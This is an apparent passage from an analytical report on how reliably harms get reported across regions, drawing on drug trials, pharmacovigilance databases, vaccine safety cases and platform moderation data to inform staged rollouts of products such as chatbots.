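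The gaps mostly disappear for severe events. Grill and colleagues found no regional difference in serious adverse events (which include deaths and hospital admissions) or in events that made patients leave the trial. In the semagacestat trials, adverse events led 11% of placebo patients to leave in both North America (43 of 381) and Eastern Europe and Russia (15 of 133). The rate may be lower in Japan (4 of 110), but the numbers are too small to establish a difference. The simplest explanation is that a hospital stay is harder to overlook than a headache, which a patient may not mention and a doctor may not record.

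In the same trials, 41% of placebo patients in Eastern Europe and Russia dropped out, compared with 24% in North America. The recorded reason was often just "participant decision", which was the reason given for 24% of all placebo patients in Eastern Europe and Russia but only 4% in North America. Some of these patients may have felt unwell and not said so, though the data cannot show how many. If so, the count of adverse events that made patients leave is too low.

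Cummings, Atri and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into globalization*, found a similar pattern with a different drug and sponsor. They pooled three 24-week trials of idalopirdine in 2,506 Alzheimer's patients from 34 countries. The drug did not slow cognitive decline. Placebo patients in Western Europe/Israel, the US/Canada and Australia/South Africa had 1.6 to 1.7 times as many recorded events as those in Eastern Europe/Turkey. Serious events and deaths were rare everywhere, and the researchers judged them comparable across regions. Placebo patients in Eastern Europe/Turkey had slightly more recorded serious events than those in Western Europe/Israel (0.08 against 0.05 per patient), despite having fewer recorded events overall.

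This is partly reassuring for a staged rollout, since it suggests that severe harm gets recorded even where minor harm does not. But in a trial, someone follows up patients who miss visits and reports hospital admissions to the sponsor. Outside a trial, the family and the hospital may know about an admission without anyone telling the company. Minor events also matter when they are early warnings of something worse.

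### Whether a drug's harm still shows

Semagacestat worsened patients' cognition, and the sponsor stopped giving it before the trials were complete. Recorded adverse events also rose in all seven regions, so any one region would have given some warning, provided it had its own placebo group.

If a region records the same share of events in the drug and placebo groups, and the drug does equal harm everywhere, the increase from placebo to drug should be proportional to that share. Eastern Europe and Russia fit this fairly well, with 60% of North America's placebo rate and 53% of its increase. But South America and Mexico had only about half of North America's placebo rate and a slightly larger increase than North America. Japan had 27% of North America's placebo rate and 74% of its increase. So a region's low background count is a poor guide to how much of a drug's harm it will miss.

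Japan showed one of the clearest signs of harm. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the Japanese increase was about 5.1 times its standard error, the amount chance alone would typically move it. North America's increase was 5.5 times its standard error, but with 771 patients instead of 217. In Eastern Europe and Russia, with 274 patients, the ratio was only 2.4. The Japanese placebo patients had few recorded events and varied little, so the drug's effect was easier to see. A developer can likewise detect harm more easily when there are few unrelated complaints. The drug may also have affected Japanese patients more strongly. Across the four trials they weighed 53 kg on average, against 73 kg in North America, so the same 140 mg pill gave them 38% more drug per kilogram.

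Idalopirdine is a harder test because its side effects were milder. The next table gives the average number of adverse events per patient over the whole trial, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Region | Placebo | Idalopirdine, 60 mg | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US/Canada | 1.63 (163) | 2.60 (95) | 0.97 |
| Asia | 1.48 (56) | 2.29 (35) | 0.81 |
| Australia/South Africa | 1.76 (37) | 2.40 (43) | 0.64 |
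| South America/Mexico | 1.24 (136) | 1.67 (96) | 0.43 |
| Western Europe/Israel | 1.64 (273) | 1.98 (207) | 0.34 |
| Eastern Europe/Turkey | 1.01 (290) | 1.24 (196) | 0.23 |

In the United States and Canada, patients on 60 mg had 60% more recorded events than placebo patients. In Eastern Europe and Turkey, they had 23% more, a difference that could be due to chance. Cummings and colleagues warn sponsors that reports from Eastern Europe and South America may not reflect the side effects seen elsewhere, and suggest that some regions may need different training and vigilance.

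If the averages and spreads in these trials are the true ones, a trial would need about 120 patients per group in the United States and Canada, and about 810 in Eastern Europe and Turkey, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A company that tested the drug only in Eastern Europe and Turkey, with about 120 patients per group, would probably conclude that it was well tolerated.

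That calculation is fragile, though, because the groups are small and the gap between the two regions' increases is just short of statistical significance. The three trials also used different doses, so the pooled placebo groups include people from a trial in which nobody received 60 mg, and the comparison is no longer properly randomised. The results from Western Europe also count against weak reporting as the explanation. Doctors there recorded as many placebo events as doctors in North America, yet the increase was only 21%. The idalopirdine results make it plausible that a mild side effect can go unrecorded in a region that records few events, but the semagacestat results are better evidence, and in them a strong effect appeared in every region.

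### When patients recorded as taking the drug were not taking it

Calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing the exposure, which trials can record incorrectly too. The TOPCAT trial tested spironolactone in patients in the Americas, Russia and Georgia who had heart failure but whose hearts still pumped out a normal share of their blood with each beat. Overall, the drug did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular death, aborted cardiac arrest and hospital admission for heart failure.

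Years later, *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, by de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues, reported tests of stored blood for canrenone, which the body makes from spironolactone. The samples came from 206 North American and 160 Russian patients, including some in the placebo group, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Modest (2017), a doctor who summarised the results, reports that among patients assigned to the drug, 66 of 70 in Russia and 76 of 101 in the United States and Canada said at the 12-month visit that they were taking it. Of those who said so, 30% of the Russians and 3% of the North Americans had no detectable canrenone.

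Reported use of the drug was higher among the Russian patients than the American patients, at 94% against 75%, but blood tests indicated about 66% against 73%. Higher reported doses were associated with more canrenone in the blood among the Americans but not among the Russians. Eileen O'Meara, one of the investigators, concluded that actual use in Russia was lower than reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Spironolactone challenges guideline writers*.

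Recording patients as taking a drug when they are not makes the drug look safer than it is. *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure* (Kintscher and Edelmann, 2023) explains that a dangerous rise in blood potassium is one of the main side effects of spironolactone. A patient who does not take the pills will not get this side effect from the drug. Analysts who trusted the Russian records would therefore have divided the number of side effects by too many users, even if doctors had recorded every side effect. An inspector who compared the trial forms with the clinic's notes might have found no discrepancy, so finding the error took a measurement that did not depend on what anyone said.

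The equivalent for a software company is to count active use instead of accounts. For example, OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go in India would have attracted some subscribers who hardly used the extra allowance, and their lack of complaints is no evidence about whether heavy use causes harm.

TOPCAT also shows that not every regional gap is a reporting problem. Pfeffer (2015) reports that the placebo group's rate of the main outcome was roughly four times as high in the Americas as in Russia and Georgia. That outcome consists of deaths, cardiac arrests and hospital admissions, which should be difficult to overlook. *Spironolactone in cardiovascular disease* offers a different explanation, that most of the patients enrolled in Russia and Georgia apparently did not have heart failure. If so, the low rate was mostly genuine and resulted from enrolling the wrong people. This would not by itself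 explain the missing canrenone, though people who feel well may have less reason to take their pills.

### Why Japan recorded so little

Adverse-event counts don't simply follow the strength of a country's institutions. Japan had the lowest adverse-event rate on placebo in both pairs of trials, even though it has universal health insurance and a well-established drug regulator. Its trial patients were also the least likely to drop out of the placebo groups, so doctors had plenty of opportunities to ask them about problems.

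Reporting habits are a plausible reason for the difference. Patients and caregivers may think a minor complaint isn't worth the doctor's time, and doctors may differ on what belongs on the form. Caregivers in Japan also reported fewer behavioural symptoms, such as agitation, at the start of the trials. The average score was 6.6 in Japan and 9.2 in North America, on a scale where higher numbers mean more disturbance. Grill and colleagues suggest that cultural differences among caregivers may have influenced both results, although the Japanese patients may really have had fewer problems.

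The comparison is complicated by differences in the drugs patients already took. Nearly half of the North American participants were already taking two Alzheimer's drugs, compared with fewer than 1% in Japan and 14% in Eastern Europe and Russia. Taking more drugs could cause more side effects, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because patients had to have been on a stable dose for at least two months before screening, and only new or worsening events counted.

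Good health is a less convincing explanation for the low counts in Eastern Europe and Russia. Patients there were the youngest on average but had the worst scores for cognition and daily functioning. People with more advanced dementia may be less able to describe their symptoms, so reporting depends more on the caregiver. In Eastern Europe and Russia, half of the patients had an adult child as their trial caregiver and 40% had a spouse, compared with 70% who had a spouse in North America. A spouse would usually be more likely than an adult child to notice a bad night or a missed meal.

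Grill and colleagues state that their data do not explain why the regions differ. Neither Alzheimer's analysis included an independent check, such as interviewing a sample of patients again or comparing the trial forms with hospital records, that could separate differences in recording from differences in health. The placebo ratios of 60% for Eastern Europe and 27% for Japan therefore combine differences in health, treatment, who was watching the patient, and what people consider worth mentioning, so they are not estimates of relative capture rates.

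## The same medicine under strong and weak reporting systems

Once a drug is on sale, companies and regulators rely mostly on passive reporting. Because people in many countries take the same product, comparing reports across countries is a rough test of how much the capture rate depends on the place.

### How many reports come from poorer countries

National authorities send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions to medicines and vaccines. At the end of 2024 it held more than 40 million reports from over 160 countries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database.

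Few of the reports in the database come from poorer countries, though the exact share depends on which countries count as poor. Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, put the total from low- and middle-income countries at 463,052 on 9 August 2022, or 1.4% of the database. That is almost certainly too low, because Africa accounted for about two-thirds of it, which leaves only 160,000 reports for all the other low- and middle-income countries, including India, China and Brazil.

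In a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, Dhakal (2025) sorted countries by a United Nations index of health, education and income, adjusted for inequality. The table covers reports from 2010 to 2022, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. The consumer column also excludes reports that do not identify the type of reporter.

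| Development level | Reports | Share of total | Sent by consumers | Well documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 842,248 | 3.6% | 14% | 56% |
| Medium (includes China) | 3,441,519 | 14.7% | 13% | 14% |
| High | 790,058 | 3.4% | 29% | 42% |
| Very high | 18,312,110 | 78.3% | 47% | 18% |

The least developed group alone sent nearly twice as many reports as Menang and colleagues counted for all low- and middle-income countries. More recently, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* that 1.6% of reports came from the WHO's African region and 4.1% from its South-East Asian region, against 43.7% from the Americas. Given both counts, the 1.4% figure probably leaves out several large countries, and the poorest countries send perhaps 4% to 6% of the world's reports.

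People in poorer countries take fewer medicines, so a low share of reports doesn't necessarily mean that less of the harm gets reported. Dhakal cites an older study in which high-income countries sent between 3 and 613 reports per million people a year and low-income countries sent between 0 and 21. Lower medicine use must explain some of that gap, but Dhakal also cites a review in which adverse drug reactions caused a median of 5.5% of hospital admissions in developing countries and 6.3% in developed ones. Among people who reach a hospital, drugs seem to do about as much harm in poor countries as in rich ones, and far fewer of the cases are reported.

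The two ranges of reporting rates also overlap, so some rich countries report less than some poor ones. In Dhakal's analysis, the development index accounted for 46% of the variation in reporting rates between countries. A developer who estimated the capture rate from national wealth would often be wrong.

In the least developed countries, doctors and pharmacists send two-thirds of the reports. These reports are more often well documented than those from the richest countries, but a harmed person who never sees a health professional is unlikely to appear in the database. Serious events account for 26% of the reports, compared with 40% in the most developed countries. This is less reassuring than the Alzheimer's trials, where serious events seemed to be recorded about equally often in every region, because outside a trial even a serious event may go unreported.

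### Collecting reports without analysing them

Africa's reports rose from about 103,000 in September 2015 to 416,000 in October 2023, but its share of the database rose only from 0.9% to 1.1% because other regions were also sending more. Most aid for drug monitoring in poorer countries has gone into collecting reports, and Menang and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone was analysing them.

Researchers surveyed 50 people who work on drug safety in 34 low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa. All 50 said their country had working procedures for collecting reports. Only 27 said it had procedures for detecting signals, and 14 for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. Nine said nobody looked for signals, and another 22 did not know how often anyone did. The researchers chose people who knew the field, so the real situation may be worse.

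Regulators in these countries withdraw drugs and issue warnings mostly by following decisions made in richer countries. This works for drugs that have already been on sale in Europe or the United States, but not for products that poorer countries receive first, such as the malaria vaccine introduced in Africa in 2019, because there is no earlier decision to follow.

Vaccine monitoring shows how quickly a capture rate can change. The WHO's minimum standard is 10 reports of adverse events a year for every 100,000 surviving infants. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* (Salman, Topf and colleagues, 2021) reports that 41% of countries met it in 2010 and 56% in 2019. In Eritrea, the immunisation programme recorded 11 adverse events in 2016 and 966 in 2018, after it trained health workers and began working with the drug regulator. Nothing suggests that vaccines became much more harmful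 in that time, so nearly all of the rise must have come from better reporting. The capture rate in 2016 was therefore probably close to 1% of the 2018 rate.

Salman and colleagues report that health workers fail to report adverse events partly because they lack forms, don't understand well what counts as an adverse event, and fear punishment. A nurse who gave an injection may expect to be blamed for whatever followed. A clinic or school that adopted a chatbot on its own initiative could have the same reason to keep quiet.

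### An estimate of the capture rate

Under-reporting is also heavy in countries with good systems. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with a fuller count of reactions. The capture rate, or share of reactions that were reported, was 6% in the median study and between 2% and 18% in the middle half of the studies.

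A similar calculation is possible for a single product, the X-ray contrast agent iopromide. In studies that followed patients after the injection, 0.62% had a reaction. The company received reports for 0.015% of the people given it. If the study patients were typical, the company learned of 0.015/0.62, or 2.4%, of reactions, about one in 41.

In the earlier example, a chatbot feature harms 50 of a million users. At a capture rate of 2.4%, we would expect 1.2 reports on average, with a 30% chance of receiving none.

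But the two iopromide figures do not measure quite the same thing. Doctors in a follow-up study record a mild rash or a bout of nausea, while busy radiology staff may treat it and see no reason to tell the manufacturer. If only a quarter of the reactions in the studies were serious enough to report, the capture rate for those would be nearly 10%. The company's figure also depends on an estimate of how many people received the product, and some of the reactions in the studies may have had other causes. The ratio also combines many countries, so it does not estimate the capture rate in a country with weak complaint channels.

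For other kinds of product, the figure may be lower than 2.4%. Reactions to a contrast agent usually begin soon after the injection, often while the patient is still with medical staff who know what they injected. Few people harmed by bad advice or a faulty credit score have a trained observer present.

### Clotting after the AstraZeneca vaccine

The clearest comparison between countries comes from thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a rare reaction to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The patient develops blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and has too few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors need a brain scan to see brain clots, a blood count to find the low platelets, and an antibody test to confirm that the vaccine is the likely cause.

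The early trials were too small to reveal the clotting syndrome. By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency knew of 30 clotting events among about 5 million recipients in Europe, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination*, a study of English health records. Clots are common enough that 30 alone would be weak evidence that the vaccine caused them. Doctors in several countries then recognised an odd combination of low platelets and clots in unusual places, which distinguished these cases from ordinary clots. By late September, the UK's voluntary reporting scheme had received 15.1 reports of the syndrome per million first or unknown doses.

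Elsewhere, the rates as of 31 August 2021 ranged from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in the Nordic countries, an 88-fold difference, according to *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* (Cho, Amarasinghe and Takashima, 2023). The figures come from AstraZeneca's own global safety database.

A lower risk or a lower capture rate in Asian countries could explain the gap. If the risk was the same everywhere, the share of cases that Asian countries captured was only about 1.1% of the Nordic share. If it was 10% of the Nordic share, the risk in the Nordic countries would have to be 8.8 times as high.

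### What hospitals in middle-income countries found

One way to separate the two is to ask hospital specialists directly instead of waiting for official reports. Van de Munckhof, Borhani-Haghighi and colleagues did this in *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis due to vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia* (2023), using an international registry of patients who developed clots in the brain's veins within four weeks of any COVID-19 vaccination. They repeatedly asked neurologists in poorer countries to contribute cases and invite colleagues to do the same.

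By August 2022 the registry had 228 cases, 165 from 18 high-income countries and 63 from seven middle-income ones (Brazil, China, India, Iran, Mexico, Pakistan and Turkey). None came from a low-income country. The researchers then applied standard criteria to decide which cases were definitely, probably or possibly the vaccine reaction.

| | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
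| Cases that met the criteria | 32 | 103 |
| Classed as definite | 16% | 68% |
| Antibody untested or result unknown | 66% | 9% |
| Diagnosed before May 2021 | 3% | 63% |
| Median age | 26 | 47 |
| Died in hospital | 23% | 43% |

A harm can remain uncertain even after a patient reaches a good hospital. Neurologists in middle-income countries found the clot and usually the low platelets, but 21 of 32 cases had no antibody result, which leaves a regulator with suspicious cases and little proof. The untested cases may include false alarms as well as true ones. Where doctors did test, the result was positive in 7 of 11 patients in middle-income countries and 87 of 94 in high-income ones. Eight of the 32 patients had received Chinese inactivated vaccines, which work differently from AstraZeneca's, so only 24 cases followed AstraZeneca's vaccine.

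Only one of the 32 patients was diagnosed before May 2021. By then, 65 of the 103 patients in high-income countries had been diagnosed, and doctors there had published a description of the condition with advice on treatment. Supply explains part of the delay, since poorer countries generally started vaccinating later. But India had been giving Covishield, its locally made version of the vaccine, since January. Doctors there probably mistook some early cases for ordinary strokes or clots because they had no reason yet to connect them with a vaccine. A country with weak complaint channels may start to find a harm only after a country with strong ones has described it.

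### Under-reporting or a difference in risk?

Van de Munckhof and colleagues do not think under-reporting alone can explain so few cases. By August 2022, India had given 1.67 billion doses of the vaccine. At the rate found in richer countries, about one case per 250,000 vaccinations, India alone would have had almost 6,700 cases of this kind of brain clot. The registry had 13 cases after Covishield, and a search of the medical literature in December 2022 found only nine published cases from all low- and middle-income countries.

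Neurologists in South Asia and the Middle East are also unlikely to overlook clots in the brain's veins, because these clots are more common there than in high-income countries, even without a vaccine. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was three days in both middle-income and high-income countries. The researchers also checked whether they had wrongly dismissed cases for lack of tests. Only 7% of the patients they had classed as unlikely to have the vaccine reaction in middle-income countries had low platelets, compared with 6% in high-income countries, so they do not seem to have rejected many real cases.

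These checks apply only to people who reached a participating hospital and had a scan. The researchers presume they missed more of the poorest patients, and say reporting within the seven countries was almost certainly incomplete. The lower death rate in middle-income countries could be a sign of missed cases, since some patients with this condition die within hours of admission and may never be diagnosed. It could also reflect younger patients and better treatment by the time most of these cases occurred. Among patients diagnosed later, the death rates were 23% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

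South Korea is a better test because it is an Asian country with a busy reporting system. By 8 August 2021, it had given 11.56 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine and received 78,058 reports of adverse events, according to *Adverse Events Following Immunization Associated with the First and Second Doses*, a study of Korean health workers. Only two of those reports were of the clotting syndrome. The study also gives figures for Germany and the UK, including reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that usually starts within minutes.

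| Country | Clotting syndrome | Anaphylaxis | Clotting reports per 100 anaphylaxis reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2 | 78 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 412 | 803 | 51 |
| Germany | 157 | 55 | 285 |

Germany had given almost the same number of doses as South Korea. It recorded fewer cases of anaphylaxis but 79 times as many reports of the clotting syndrome. If Koreans were simply reluctant to report vaccine reactions, South Korea's counts of both should be low. Like the reporting odds ratio, this comparison cancels out under-reporting that affects both reactions equally, and it suggests that much of the gap between Asia and Europe was a real difference in risk.

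This does not settle the matter, because the last column also differs more than fivefold between the UK and Germany, two countries with strong systems. Countries gave the vaccine to different age groups at different times, and Korea restricted it to people over 50 in July 2021. Anaphylaxis is also much easier to recognise than the clotting syndrome. Korea received 787 reports of thrombocytopenic purpura, in which low platelets cause bruising, and if a fifth of those patients had undetected clots, the gap with Germany would disappear. Korean hospitals seem unlikely to have missed that many, but the figures do not rule it out.

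Reporting was much patchier in the WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes Korea. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* (Amarasinghe, Cho and colleagues, 2023) found that 21 countries and areas there used the AstraZeneca vaccine, but only 12 supplied figures on the clotting syndrome. Six of the 12 reported no cases. Rates in the other six ranged from 0.2 to 17.2 per million doses, almost the same as the range between Asia and the Nordic countries.

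Some countries gave so few doses that a count of zero means very little. The region as a whole reported 4.2 cases per million doses. At that rate, a small Pacific country that gave 100,000 doses would be expected to report 0.42 cases and would have a 66% chance of reporting none.

Adverse events totalled about 130 per 100,000 doses both in the Pacific islands and in the rest of the region, and Amarasinghe and colleagues infer that every country had at least a basic working system. That inference is fair, but a system can collect thousands of reports of fever and still miss a disease that takes a scan and two blood tests to identify. Cho and colleagues, who work at the same WHO office, say that poorer countries may well have missed clotting cases because they lacked diagnostic equipment, and that at first there was no clear definition of what to look for.

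Reporting systems can also overcount harm. In April 2021, weekly reports from four countries in the region gave anaphylaxis rates from 3.2 to 127.9 per million doses, depending on the vaccine. A year later the range was 0.3 to 13.7. Health workers had probably been so alert to anaphylaxis that they diagnosed it too often. When clusters of cases appeared in several Vietnamese provinces late in 2021, investigators concluded that overdiagnosis was likely, and the problem eased after clinicians received training. Rates from the first months of a launch can therefore be too high or too low, and a developer decides whether to expand during those months.

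### If Asia had been the early market

Suppose AstraZeneca had released the vaccine first in the Asian countries with 0.2 reports per million doses, and planned to expand after 5 million doses. It would have expected one report, with a 37% chance of receiving none and an 8% chance of receiving three or more. At the Nordic rate, the same number of doses would have produced 88 reports.

For a 95% chance of at least one report, the company would have needed 15 million doses in Asia but only 170,000 in the Nordic countries. For a 95% chance of at least three reports, it would have needed about 32 million doses in Asia and 360,000 in the Nordic countries.

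The first stage would have given the Nordic countries almost no warning, whether cases in Asia went unrecorded or did not occur. If they went unrecorded, dozens of people in the early market may have had clots that nobody linked to the vaccine, and the remedy is better diagnosis and reporting. If Asian populations were less susceptible, better reporting in Asia would have found little more, and the only remedy is to include people from the later markets in the first stage.

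### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

Van de Munckhof and colleagues cite an earlier vaccine, Pandemrix, as a precedent for differences in susceptibility. European countries used Pandemrix, made by GlaxoSmithKline, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Some children and teenagers who received it developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder in which people fall asleep suddenly during the day. The risk is partly genetic.

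The first signals of narcolepsy came from Finland and Sweden in August 2010, months after the vaccination campaigns had ended, so even two countries with excellent health systems found the harm too late to affect the rollout. Narcolepsy begins gradually, families may take months to seek help for a sleepy teenager, and a doctor has little reason to ask about a flu vaccine given the previous winter.

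The first Nordic warnings of narcolepsy after vaccination came from doctors who noticed an unusual number of cases and reported them. National health records, which researchers can link to vaccination records, were most useful afterwards, for testing the suspicion. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence of Childhood Narcolepsy in Finland* (Nohynek et al., 2012) linked the Finnish records for people aged 4 to 19 and found 9.0 cases per 100,000 person-years among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated. That came to about one extra case for every 16,000 people vaccinated.

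High coverage also helped, because it produced enough cases for doctors to notice. About three-quarters of Finns in this age group received the vaccine. In a country with 900,000 people of that age, 75% coverage would lead to about 42 extra cases, while 10% coverage would lead to about six, spread over many clinics. Doctors would be much less likely to detect the harm at 10% coverage, even if they were just as skilled and had equally good records.

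The thirteenfold difference is hard to attribute to publicity, because Nohynek and colleagues' main analysis counted only people who had first sought medical help before news linking the vaccine to narcolepsy broke in mid-August 2010. After the news, parents of vaccinated children may have been quicker to seek a diagnosis, and doctors quicker to make one. Publicity could therefore have inflated later estimates that include cases found after that date.

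Far fewer healthy children had received Pandemrix in England than in the Nordic countries. In *Risk of Narcolepsy in Children and Young People Receiving AS03 Adjuvanted Pandemic A/H1N1 2009 Influenza Vaccine*, Miller and colleagues (2013) searched the records of specialist sleep and neurology centres and found a roughly fourteenfold increase in the odds of narcolepsy after vaccination. The harm had also occurred in England, but because there were fewer cases to notice, it took a deliberate search to establish it.

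### Uneven reporting among rich countries

Bedinvetmab, a monthly injection for arthritis pain in dogs, had something closer to a staged regional rollout. Zoetis began selling it in Europe in 2021 and in the United States in 2023. Reporting rates per dose varied between countries, even among rich countries with plenty of vets and well-funded regulators. Dogs can't describe their symptoms, so every report depended on an owner noticing a change and an owner or vet reporting it.

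Differences like these make it hard to compare one stage of a rollout with the next. If vets in the second country report twice as readily as vets in the first, the drug will seem to become more dangerous as it spreads, or safer if the company launches in the opposite order. To compare stages, a company needs some measure of how readily vets in each country report, such as the number of reports they send about an older product with a known risk.

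### When a few reports are enough

A harm can sometimes be detected even where reporting is sparse. Health workers in much of Africa give ivermectin to whole communities to control river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. In people who also carry very large numbers of another worm, *Loa loa*, the drug can cause severe and sometimes fatal brain illness. An analysis of VigiBase reports on ivermectin found a signal of serious reactions in the African data, although African countries had sent few reports.

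Harm from ivermectin is easier to detect than harm from most products. The brain illness is dramatic and begins within days of a dose, and health workers know who took the drug and when. The analysts also measured whether such reactions made up an unusually large share of the reports, so a general shortage of African reports did not distort the result. But doctors had known about the danger for years and were looking for it. The case is therefore better evidence that sparse reports can confirm a known harm than that they can reveal a new one.

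Menang and colleagues mention two more recent signals from African countries. In Eritrea, the malaria treatment artesunate-amodiaquine caused involuntary movements in children and young adults. In Uganda, the HIV drug dolutegravir was linked to high blood sugar. Involuntary movements are hard for a family to overlook, and people with HIV return regularly to clinics that can test their blood. Eritrea also has one of Africa's more active monitoring systems. It has only a few million inhabitants but accounted for 7.9% of the African reports in VigiBase as of August 2022.

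## User reports and moderation by language on social platforms

In the least developed countries, doctors and pharmacists send most reports of drug reactions, but anyone on a social platform can report a harmful post by pressing a button next to it. The button looks much the same in every country, but whether anyone understands the report and acts on it can depend on the language of the post. The evidence comes from company records, leaked documents, official inquiries, and outsiders who submit material they know breaks the rules.

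### From the button to a decision

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company handled reports in the European Union in the first half of 2025. A user can report a post for breaking Facebook's own rules or for being illegal. Software ranks reported posts, along with posts picked out by Facebook's filters, by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. If Facebook reviews the post and leaves it up, the user can ask for another review. After that, the user may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions.

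Language barriers can stop a report at any of these steps. People who cannot read the rules may not know that a post breaks them. A filter that was not trained on the language may rank the report so low that nobody opens it. A reviewer who does not read the language has to trust a machine translation or guess. Some people can appeal only in English. *Closing the AI equity gap* (Massally and Louie, 2024) describes this problem among sellers on online marketplaces.

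Even in the EU, people who report posts are less successful on appeal than people who write them. Facebook received 1.94 million appeals against decisions to leave ordinary posts up and removed 190,252 posts as a result, about 10%. It received 2.25 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed and restored about 35%. Facebook may have been right to reject most of the reporters' appeals, since people also report posts they merely dislike.

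Reports from organisations are also more likely to lead to action. Facebook acted on 19% of ordinary users' notices of illegal content, but on 79% of the 401 notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert groups approved by national authorities. The second figure would fall to 43% if it included another 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal. An early market without such groups lacks what seems to be the more effective way to report content.

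### How many reviewers read each language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation data twice a year, including the number of reviewers for each official EU language. The table combines Meta's reviewer numbers for mid-2025 with Facebook's monthly users in the countries where each language is the main one. The reviewers also handle Instagram, so the ratios are useful only for comparing languages.

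| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Reviewers per million users | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 | 6.8% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 17 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 | 9.7% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | over 1 | 24.7% |
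| Irish | 0 | unknown | 0 | 6.3% |

Smaller languages do not always have fewer reviewers per user. Croatian, for example, has more than German. But a very small team cannot cover every hour of the week, even when its ratio of reviewers to users is high. If three Latvian reviewers each work 40 hours a week, they can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, and the only Maltese reviewer can cover 40. The lack of Irish reviewers probably matters less, because most people in Ireland post in English. Meta also says that reviewers can judge some violations, such as nudity, without knowing the language, and it has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for those.

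*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers at six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. It finds that smaller platforms have no moderators for the national languages of millions of their EU users. Even widely spoken languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

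The legal duty covers only the EU's official languages. The College of Europe argues that this leaves out Arabic, which about 1.1% of EU residents say they can speak. Much less information is available for countries outside the EU. Meta publishes some staffing information for Türkiye, but PBS reported in 2022 that the company had consistently refused to say how many moderators it had in countries where English is not the main language, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

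### Why published error rates say little about missed harm

The last column of the table gives the share of automated removals that Facebook later reversed. Meta uses this as a rough indicator of accuracy, but it doesn't count harmful posts left up, and it depends partly on people appealing. Irish has no reviewers and one of the lowest rates, but the low rate may only mean that few people contested a decision.

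A more useful measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that a filter catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the EU's new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported overall recall of 52%, and Instagram reported 73%.

YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content and a recall of 0.15%. Both figures can be true, because if 1% of videos break the rules, a filter that flags nothing is still 99% accurate. But YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect a mistake or an unusual definition. To estimate recall, a company must find violations that its filter missed, which requires people or software able to read the language.

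The new format was meant to allow comparisons between languages, but only four of the eight platforms broke down their figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of posts.

Counts of what happened to user reports are unreliable too. Platforms must also log each moderation decision in a public EU database, so the database and the platforms' own reports should roughly agree. For the same six months, Snapchat logged 1,755,538 actions following ordinary notices of illegal content but gave 2,961 in its report. X logged none and reported 388,095. Facebook's figures were closer, with 186,213 logged and 155,213 reported. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the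 two datasets and interpret the rules differently. If outsiders cannot establish how many reports led to action in Europe, where the law requires disclosure, they are unlikely to manage it in a country without such a law.

### Who appeals to the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board accepts appeals from almost anywhere, so its early figures give a rough idea of which users reach the end of the complaint process. It received about 1.1 million cases in its first 14 months, up to the end of 2021. According to Tribune Online, 49.4% came from the United States and Canada, 2.7% from central and south Asia, and 1.7% from sub-Saharan Africa.

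About 9% of Facebook's roughly 2.9 billion monthly users were then in the United States and Canada. Users there were therefore about ten times as likely to appeal as users elsewhere. The gap with central and south Asia was even wider, because India alone had more Facebook users than the United States and Canada combined.

Meta's Oversight Board said in its first annual report that the number of complaints understated the number of problems, and it questioned whether Meta had invested enough in moderating languages other than English, according to Inc42's *Meta’s Oversight Board Raises Concerns on Insufficient Moderation Of Non-English Content*.

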